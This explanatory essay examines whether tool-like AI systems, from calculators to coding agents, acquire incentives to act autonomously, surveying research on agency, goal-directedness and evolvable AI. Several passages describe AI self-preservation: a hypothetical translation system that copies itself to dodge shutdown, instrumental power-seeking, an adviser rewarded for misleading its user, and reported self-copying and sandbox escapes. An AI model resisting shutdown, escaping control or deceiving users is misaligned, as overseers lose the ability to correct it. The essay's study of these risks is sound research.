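# Do tool-like AI systems have incentives of their own to act autonomously?

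## What does it mean to call an AI system a tool?

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as "just a tool" that, like a pocket calculator, does what someone asks and nothing more. If that description is right, a more capable system is simply a better instrument, and any harm it does traces back to the person using it. Many AI safety researchers doubt that the description fits every system, because some systems choose and carry out long series of actions, and training can leave a system with tendencies that nobody intended. The two standard terms in this debate are "tool" and "agent". A tool computes and displays a result and leaves every action to a person, while an agent chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, usually over several steps.

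The linguist Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, recalls a presenter on an education panel asking what the big deal was, since generative AI was like a calculator. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called its chatbot ChatGPT "a calculator for words". In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, described even AI agents as tools and said people should not treat them as humanlike beings (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*). A Chinese news item from the same week, 东方财富网's *黄仁勋称AI没有意识* (2026), reports that Huang said agents have no consciousness and compared them to robot vacuums and dishwashers for that reason.

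Rodriguez Louro gives the example of a calculator, which returns 111 every time someone enters 888 ÷ 8. Anyone who thinks of an AI system this way makes four assumptions: it computes a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output; it has no stake in what people do with the output; its outputs don't affect its own inputs; and it does nothing until someone gives it an input.

These assumptions can fail separately. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but it changes the temperature it measures, and it does so all night without anyone asking. Huang's robot vacuum starts on a schedule and picks its own path. So "tool" in Huang's sense means roughly a machine without a mind, and many such machines act on their surroundings. Rodriguez Louro's case against the comparison is mostly about other matters, such as badly paid data work, the demand for power and water, and bias against less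 prestigious forms of English. All of these could be true of software that acts only when asked.

The public disagreement over whether AI is a tool is partly about definitions. The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, responds that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on itself, which current machines cannot do. By that standard, a program could book flights and send emails for a week without being an agent. Other writers make agency part of the definition of AI. In a much-cited 2008 paper, for example, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro counted a system as an artificial intelligence only if it had goals and tried to achieve them by acting in the world. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection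 2* identifies this premise as the point in dispute. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares seven accounts of agency from the technical literature. One requires only that a system take actions that consistently help to achieve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. An observer can check this by watching what the system does, without settling whether it has a mind.

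### Karnofsky's distinction

According to LessWrong, the forum where the idea first drew wide discussion, the term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky. In 2012, Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He objected in a critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that the institute took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent.

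Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program rates several possible routes by length, expected traffic and similar factors, and shows the user the highest-rated one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings to get another. Karnofsky wrote that the program is far more intelligent than its user at planning routes, yet has no reason to trick anyone.

The general form of the distinction is short. Let A be the possible actions, D the data the program holds, and P the quantity the user cares about, such as a short journey. Both kinds of program begin by finding

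a* = the action in A with the highest predicted P, given D.

A tool then displays a*, with a summary of its likely consequences and of the alternatives, while an agent executes a*. Both do the same calculation, so the tool's may be as sophisticated as the agent's.

Karnofsky concluded that it is a category error to say the tool "wants" something, because the word does not apply to that kind of thing. The program picks out a maximum only in the way a spreadsheet finds the largest number in a column. Neither the calculation nor the display is an instruction to raise P in the world. Karnofsky granted that an observer could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to the behaviour of Google Maps afterwards, as to any set of actions, but no such function drives the program. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but that would be an error rather than deception.

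An earlier version appears in emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, thought that a powerful question-answering machine might be dangerous, and Karnofsky replied with a few lines of mock code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps the best. Its last line reports that action. The data and the list of actions stay fixed throughout, so the program, like the calculator, has no influence over its own inputs. Karnofsky added in 2012 that if more data would help, the tool can report this and explain why, and people can decide whether to collect it.

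The argument depends on a condition that Karnofsky stated openly, that programmers can separate the calculation from whatever follows it. They could do so in nearly all the software of the time, and Karnofsky expected the same of general AI. Armstrong soon answered in *Tools versus agents* that a tool's advice could itself be dangerous, and Yudkowsky (2012) classed such systems as "planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Tallinn had raised a different worry in the emails. Asked which part of Karnofsky's mock code was troubling, Tallinn named the function that makes the predictions, which the code calls by name but leaves blank. Programmers don't write that function by hand in today's AI systems, so how well the comparison with Google Maps holds depends a good deal on how the function is produced.

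### How developers make a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To write a reply, software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the function again. This makes the model slightly different from a calculator, because each output becomes part of the next input.

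Developers set the model's adjustable numbers by training. They choose a quantity to raise or lower, called the objective, and a procedure changes the numbers in small steps to improve it. During pretraining, the long first stage, the objective is the model's error in predicting the next token across an enormous collection of text, which training lowers. After pretraining, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), the model is not oriented toward any particular goal, except perhaps predicting the next token when prompted. The calculator comparison is most plausible at this point.

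After pretraining, developers usually also train the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* quotes the textbook definition by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes it as learning from interaction what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward. The reward may come from people's ratings of the model's replies or from an automatic check. *How to Count AIs* gives mathematical proofs, puzzles with definite solutions, and programming problems that come with tests as examples of tasks that can be checked automatically. The model attempts the task, and training makes the steps that led to a correct result more likely next time. Unlike pretraining, which compares the model's output with existing text, reinforcement learning evaluates the results.

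The last piece is the scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its commands. A model by itself can only produce text. If it writes a command to delete a file, nothing happens unless another program runs the command. The same model can therefore be part of a tool on one computer and part of an agent on another, and the difference may be a few dozen lines of code unrelated to its training.

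### Where autonomous behaviour could come from

Suppose a company uses a model running in a scaffold to translate a large program into another programming language. Halfway through, the system receives a notice that the machine will shut down in ten minutes. It copies its work to a second machine and continues there. Nobody at the company remembers asking it to do that, and several quite different explanations would fit its behavior.

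One kind of incentive is a built-in drive, a motive that designers put into the system on purpose. For example, they might add a bonus to the objective for every hour of operation. Researchers have more often used bonuses for novelty, which push a system to explore. Such a drive is written down somewhere, so an engineer could find and delete it.

The model might instead be imitating people. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, a research organisation that works on non-agentic AI, argues that pretraining has this effect because some of the people who wrote the training text were expressing goals. A model that learns to continue their sentences also learns what pursuing a goal looks like, including bad goals. Many characters in human writing refuse to abandon a job, and a model that continues such text well may also refuse to abandon one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent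 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that ordinary human self-preservation, inherited in this way, could be a serious danger in a system with superhuman abilities.

Rewarding a system for results could produce the same behaviour even without human examples to imitate. If attempts that ended early earned no reward during reinforcement learning, training would have strengthened whatever kept an attempt going, even if the developers never thought about shutdowns.

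Or the system may have arrived at the move as a means to an end. A machine that is off cannot finish a translation, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another. Bengio and colleagues cite arguments and case studies suggesting that self-preservation and the pursuit of power are likely to emerge in this way whatever the initial goal. The system still needs some initial goal, but the company's request would be enough, so a harmless instruction can lead to behaviour the user never considered.

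The most mundane explanation is that the model did nothing unusual. The scaffold may contain a line that moves any unfinished job to another machine, or a user may have typed an instruction to keep going whatever happens. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed an extreme version of this in 2011. Tallinn pointed out that a passive predictor becomes a powerful optimiser once someone connects it to a trivial "master" program, such as one that repeatedly queries the predictor for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was probably easy, but answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one. Both were right. Adding the loop does not change the predictor, but the two together are an agent.

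The cause lies wholly outside the model only in this last case. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes designing systems this way, by keeping the predictor free of goals and putting any agency into human procedures or scaffold code that people can read and audit. The paper warns that if developers let the predictor interact with the world and then train it on the results, they reintroduce pressure that selects outputs by their consequences. The model can then learn behavior that originally came from the scaffold, so the separation may not last.

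More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and an engineer could not tell which ones do from the copied files alone. The engineer would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by removing the line from the scaffold and sending the shutdown notice again.

### Incentives and dispositions

Even a clear understanding of a system's objective is not enough to predict how the system will behave. Suppose engineers train a robot vacuum by reinforcement learning, giving it a point for every gram of dust it picks up. The vacuum would score higher by emptying its bin onto the carpet and sweeping up the same dust again than by cleaning the room once. The objective therefore contains an incentive to make a mess. An incentive in this sense is a property of an objective that gives a better score to systems that influence some part of the world.

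A trained system's disposition is what it actually tends to do, such as whether a particular vacuum empties its bin onto the carpet. If the bin stayed locked throughout training, no vacuum ever earned points by emptying it, so reinforcement learning had no such behavior to strengthen. The vacuum therefore just cleans, even though the points system gives it an incentive to empty the bin.

A system can also learn a disposition that its objective doesn't reward. If dust always lay along the walls of the training rooms, the vacuum may have learned to follow walls, which the objective never rewarded in itself. In a house where the dust lies in the middle of the floor, it may keep following them. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of failure as goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and safety tests but different behaviour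 once people use it. Analysing the objective can miss such a disposition. Likewise, showing that an objective rewards influence over the world is not yet evidence that any system trained on it seeks influence.

The word "intrinsic" tends to blur these distinctions. Someone who says that AI has no intrinsic incentive to act may mean that no designer installed a drive, which is true of an ordinary language model fresh from pretraining. They could also mean that the objective gives no credit for affecting the world, which depends on how the developers set up the training, or that the finished system never acts unasked, which has to be tested by experiment. Someone who says the opposite may be thinking of habits picked up from human writing, or of a scaffold that runs all night. The two could both be right, because they may be talking about different sources of behaviour. Once they name a source,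 an engineer can check the claim by reading the objective, or by switching off the scaffold and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

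## What separates a calculator, a narrow tool and an agent?

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that even the companies that build AI agents define them differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic requires the language model itself to direct the process and its use of tools. Software that follows a fixed list of steps and calls a model at each one could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent instead grade systems on five scales: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time.

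Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a scheme with only three parts in *The Scientist AI*. They work at LawZero and needed the scheme for a system they are designing to have as little agency as possible.

### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.

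Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system favours some outcomes over others and adapts its behaviour to reach them. Fornasiere and colleagues say a system has a preference if it breaks a symmetry by favouring one of two outcomes that are otherwise alike. A chess engine favours winning over losing. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, has no preference among them if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. It acquires one if its designers double the weight on one category. For example, a spam filter whose training counts missed spam twice will lean towards calling a doubtful message spam.

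Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, or roughly how efficiently a system gains knowledge and uses it.

All three are matters of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on every one. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. A highly intelligent system with strong goals can't affect anything if it has no affordances, and a system with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular way. Here is roughly how seven familiar systems score.

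| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Shows a number | None | Minimal |
| Thermostat | Switches the heating on and off | Low: one temperature, one fixed rule | Minimal |
| Route planner | Shows routes | Some: ranks short journeys above long ones | Moderate, roads only |
| Protein-structure predictor | Shows the likely shape of a molecule | None | High, proteins only |
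| Chess engine | Chooses moves on a board | High: favours winning | High, chess only |
| Chatbot | Sends text to a person | Varies with its training and instructions | High and broad |
| Coding agent | Edits files, runs programs, often goes online | High once it has a task, but uneven | High and broad |

Fornasiere and colleagues discuss only the chess engine and language models, so the other rows apply their definitions to new cases. The route planner is the most debatable case. It ranks short journeys above long ones, just as a chess engine ranks winning positions above losing ones, so it also breaks the symmetry. Karnofsky would deny that this means it wants anything, but either way its affordances are limited to showing a route.

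Narrowness and agency are different dimensions, though people often use "narrow AI" and "tool" interchangeably. A chess engine is useless outside chess, yet it pursues a win over dozens of moves against an opponent trying to stop it. A newly pretrained language model can continue a contract, a recipe or a love letter, yet Fornasiere and colleagues count it as having no goal as a predictor until a scaffold or further training supplies one. Restricting a system to one subject therefore doesn't make it a tool. Nor does it make the system safe. The chess engine is harmless mainly because it can only move pieces, while a program that only trades a single share can lose a firm's money overnight.

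### Does it help to assume a goal?

People who judge by eye how goal-directed a system is can easily disagree. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. An observer treats the system as if it had beliefs and goals, predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals, and checks whether the predictions are accurate. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

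The rules of division predict that a calculator will display 111 for 888 ÷ 8. Saying that it wants to display the right answer gives the same prediction, so the goal adds nothing. For a thermostat, the goal can even mislead. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it closes a switch when the sensor falls below 20 degrees" usually give the same prediction. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold, and only the second description predicts this. A goal is more useful for predicting a strong chess engine. Nobody can follow its calculations by hand, but anyone who knows the game and assumes the engine is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen and probably win.

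MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They build a model of how a system would behave if it were pursuing a given goal with some level of skill and were otherwise as random as possible. They adjust the skill level until the model predicts the system's actions as well as it can, and then compare it with random guessing:

score = average of [log P(action, assuming the goal) − log P(action, choosing at random)]

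In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small maze, with cheese either to the left or to the right, and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A model that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score 0.

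MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, so a calculator has no goal-directedness towards the weather. But it would get the maximum score for the goal of displaying correct answers, because it always displays them. The formula compares the goal with random guessing and leaves out the mechanical description, which already predicts everything a calculator does. A high score therefore means that a goal fits the behaviour, even if the goal isn't needed to predict it. The score also doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and avoiding it, so a mouse that always fled from the cheese would get 0.69 as well.

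In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. They point out that the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and that all three predict the same moves in the maze. Adding a second mouse makes the measurement harder, because each animal's best move then depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system.

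The problem of rival goals is serious for AI. For example, the translation system copied itself to a second machine when it received a shutdown notice. Until the notice arrived, it would have behaved the same way whether its goal was "finish the translation" or "finish the translation unless someone shuts the machine down". Sending the notice distinguishes the two goals. The objection is therefore strong against inferring a goal from ordinary behaviour, but weaker against experiments that create a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different actions.

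### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build that kind of experiment into their definition in *Discovering Agents*. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size may block a pipe as well as any engineer could, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets prices to make a profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

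Kenton and colleagues also use a mouse on ice, which starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it heads left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips the opposite way with probability 0.75, those two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left in order to end up on the right. That reversal is the evidence of agency, since a mouse that turned right out of habit would keep turning right.

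If an installer replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooling unit on the same switch, the thermostat turns the unit on when the room falls below 20 degrees. The room gets colder, and the unit stays on. The thermostat does not adapt to the change, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have reversed the rule had they known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but once frozen, the policy generally won't adapt.

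A calculator fails the test even more clearly. If someone wired its display to a lock that opens at 111, or agreed to pay a customer whatever number appears, 888 ÷ 8 would still come out as 111. Including the manufacturer changes the result here too, because the company would make different calculators if customers switched to counting in twelves. Nearly every designed object passes once its designers are included, so the wider version of the test is of little use for sorting calculators from robots. It is more useful for finding out what the process of making a system responds to. Calculator makers respond to customers who need correct sums. Reinforcement learning responds to whatever earns reward, usually with nobody reviewing each adjustment. Pretraining responds only to existing text, so it would produce the same model even if people began to react completely differently to the model's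 predictions.

A coding agent is harder to classify than a thermostat. The numbers inside its model may be fixed, but the model reads text, and the text can describe a change in what its actions do. If someone leaves a note in the project folder saying that the "clean" command now deletes the customer database, a competent coding agent will probably stop using the command, without any retraining. Kenton and colleagues class humans as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and they point out that it is easy to tell people about such changes in ordinary language. By this test, a coding agent behaves more like a person than like a thermostat.

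Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which variables the investigator includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. This choice can matter a lot, as it did for the thermostat and as it does for AI models when someone has to decide whether the software around the model is part of the system.

### A network that rates chess moves

A chess system from Google DeepMind is right on the border. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, which produced about 15 billion ratings. They then trained a classifier, a network with 270 million parameters, to predict which of 128 bands from 0% to 100% Stockfish's rating fell into for a given position and move. The network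 never searches through possible continuations as ordinary chess engines do.

If this network only printed a rating next to each move for a person at a chessboard, it would be a narrow tool. To make it play, Ruoss and colleagues used a program that collected the network's rating of every legal move and chose the highest, with no change to the network itself. The combination reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. This fits poorly with the three-part account, which counts a chess engine as goal-directed but not a classifier trained this way.

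One response is that agency comes from how a system is used. Tallinn's predictor and its "master" program, for example, pursue a win only when they run together. *How to Count AIs* supports a similar view of language models, in which an AI agent's goals emerge from its training, prompts and accumulated memories, and need not belong to any single model or running copy. A model would then be only one part of an agent.

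The other response is that agency lies in the model, because training determines what its outputs are optimized to achieve. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network only to match Stockfish's ratings, so what a reader might do with a rating had no effect on training. Imagine a second adviser that displays its ratings in the same way but was trained by reinforcement learning, with reward based on how many games its user won. If that user likes to sacrifice pieces but usually botches the follow-up, the adviser would earn more reward by underrating a brilliant sacrifice so that the user plays something safer. The second adviser therefore has an incentive to mislead, even though neither program moves the pieces itself. The causal test also distinguishes the two. If the user became better at sacrifices, retraining would change the second adviser's ratings but not those of the network that copies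 Stockfish.

The second response gets closer to what worries people about AI, since it picks out systems whose outputs aim at an effect on the user. But a classifier that copies Stockfish's ratings well will still play as if it preferred winning, because Stockfish searches for moves that win and its ratings reflect that. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by reinforcement from games against itself. With look-ahead search switched off, its move-choosing network scored 2292 in their tournament and their classifier scored 2299, a difference well within the margin of error. (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network, also without search, beat a human player rated above 2100 by five games to nil.) An opponent could hardly have told from the strength of play which network had learned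 from winning and losing and which had only learned to predict another program's ratings.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Skill and goal-directedness are easy to confuse, because a system may fail at a task through lack of ability or through lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

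goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average, and a model using all its skill would build an 18 cm tower. If the model actually builds a 16.5 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because 16.5 is halfway between 15 and 18. A model with little skill can still score 1 if it uses all the skill it has.

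The experiment used blocks in a simulated world described in text. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10% each time. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. In others it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with a 20% chance that its action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. To estimate what full effort would achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill alone, for instance by asking for the height of a single block, and then simulated a builder with exactly those skills. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

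Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly because they didn't measure enough. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

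The models kept roughly the same order across all the tasks. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable disposition of a model, which gives some support to the view that agency lies in the model as well as in how it is used. But the evidence is limited, because all eight models date from early 2025 or before and were tested in one toy world. Training may also have taught them to keep answers short, in which case they were trading the assigned goal against brevity. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of goals they had assigned, so a model with a low score could still have some other goal.

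Newer coding agents also stop too soon on some long jobs. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could produce a set number of distinct, valid items, such as items collected from a code repository, while a separate program checked the count. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items. With 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition. These agents could do the individual steps but lacked the persistence to finish the job, and a scaffold that counts the items can supply some of that persistence.

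Behaviour alone can't show whether a wrong move comes from a weak goal or a mistaken picture of the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, find its way through text mazes of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares. They trained probes, small separate networks that read the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map it was working from. The best probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, so many of its errors look like sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. Arghal and colleagues have not yet shown that this inner map causes the moves. When they altered the internal activity, the model's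 choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

Some of their mazes also come close to the kind of causal test Kenton and colleagues describe. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. The model had adapted without retraining to a change in what its action would achieve, but only partly. In the mazes without a door, 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards the useless key. When two equally short routes led to the exit and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time, though the task didn't reward this. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games.

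## Does a system built without drives want nothing?

The model that went out of its way for useless keys had a habit that nobody designed, but such a habit falls far short of a will to live. Many people have a will to live in mind when they deny that software wants anything. They think that animals struggle to survive because evolution shaped them to, and that a computer program, which has no such history, will want nothing unless a programmer deliberately adds a drive.

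The engineer Eric Drexler defends a careful version of this view in an essay for the website AI Prospects, *The Resource Frame*, which appeared in November 2025 and which Drexler revised in January 2026. The argument has three premises:

1. Animals have survival drives because natural selection acted on whole organisms, which either lived to reproduce or did not.
2. AI development selects parameters, designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks. It does not select whole systems for their own survival.
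3. Nothing else in AI development supplies such drives.

If all of these are true, AI systems have no survival drives by default, however intelligent they become.

This conclusion is narrower than "AI wants nothing". Drexler denies that AI development by default produces "foundational" drives, which organise everything else a creature does, as survival and reproduction do in animals. Drexler accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, that they pose serious risks, and that capable ones are not automatically safe. Drexler also accepts instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, but only for systems that act on a final goal and don't merely reason about one.

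Drexler adds that people who think capability itself is dangerous carry a heavier burden of proof than he does. They must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs stay under control. This argument works against the universal claim, but not against the narrower claim that many of the systems companies actually build will turn out badly.

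### Natural selection and breeding

The premise about animals is the least controversial, but selection on whole organisms does not always produce fierce self-interest, as dogs show. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine?*, a response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that competition between companies would subject AI systems to natural selection, which would favour selfish ones. His argument relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems plausibly meet all three.

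Dogs meet these conditions too, but in many breeds people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, which made the breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore focus on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated while people decide which animals breed, and it "goes feral" when the animals regain that choice. By this standard AI is domesticated, because OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

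So the premise should be that *blind* selection produces survival drives. This correction helps the case for "yes", which now holds even if AI development is a kind of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich warn, however, that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

The premise about AI development is also mostly right about training. No training step measures how long the model will stay switched on. Drexler notes that training also differs from evolution in that an unsuccessful intermediate version of a model still provides information that improves the next one, whereas an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing further. Many AI products also combine dozens of models for a single job and then discard the combination, so it is unclear which "self" selection could preserve.

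Selection does continue after training, because companies keep the products that sell. Drexler compares this to animal breeding and expects it to favour systems that please people. That could still be disastrous, as with social media feeds that companies tune to hold attention. Boudry and Friederich add that commercial competition sometimes makes a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because people use it for so many purposes and engineers understand so little of how it works internally. But farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and their selection was still not the blind kind that favours selfishness.

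### The dispute over evolvable AI

In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels challenged the comparison with dogs. They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

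Their main objection, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers selected traits that had no effect on their ability to control an animal's reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. They also argue that imperfect control would favour whichever systems escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

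Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry points out that engineers have been selecting chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. The example shows that skill can grow without a desire to dominate. But it is weak evidence about a system that can write software and read about its own developers, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board and has no information about its operators.

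The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download, copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without any central plan. On his view, if some users select for systems that evade filters or addict their customers, the harm comes from what those users want, as it does with cigarettes. This argument supports the claim that selection isn't blind, but it does little to protect people from a system that someone bred to deceive.

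Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers of complex systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledged that evolution had not caused this copying, but said that the copying could open the way to uncontrolled evolution. Because so much was at stake, they wanted regulators to act before the danger was certain.

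In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution also causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. Dog breeders also judged dogs by their outward behaviour. A reader objected below the essay that agents running OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape shows that people can lose control of a running system. To become feral in Boudry's sense, the system would also have to keep making varied copies of itself, with the most successful ones spreading.

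Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides now disagree mostly about how close such evolution is, and neither has a way to measure that. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators will need such a measure before they can tell which systems require controls.

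In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (October 2026) studied selection on whole agents by running small markets of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. In each round, every agent got the same problem, of the form (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. Each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one, whose prompt a language model produced by rewriting that of one of the most profitable survivors.

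In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Another market had no penalty for mistakes but charged one unit per token of output. Agents there began by writing about 309 tokens per answer, which lost them about 209 units a round. At that rate, an agent would use up its starting balance of 1,000 units in five rounds.

Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, though a wrong answer earned no more than a right one. Short answers were cheaper, and the model made more mistakes when it wrote out less of its working. The agents could not have planned these changes, since they never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory. Accuracy did not fall in a third set of runs, where agents disappeared at random, so rewriting the prompts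 was not enough to cause the drop.

The experiment supports the warning that selecting for one trait can unintentionally change another. But although whole agents survived or disappeared, selection produced careless arithmetic and nothing like a will to live. The agents could only submit answers, so a tendency to guard against removal would not have helped them. A market of agents that could copy their own files or hide from whoever removes them would be a harder test.

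### Other sources of goals

Even if animals got their drives from blind selection and AI development involves no such selection, it doesn't follow that AI systems have no drives, because drives could have another source. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else supplies drives, and that premise has the least support.

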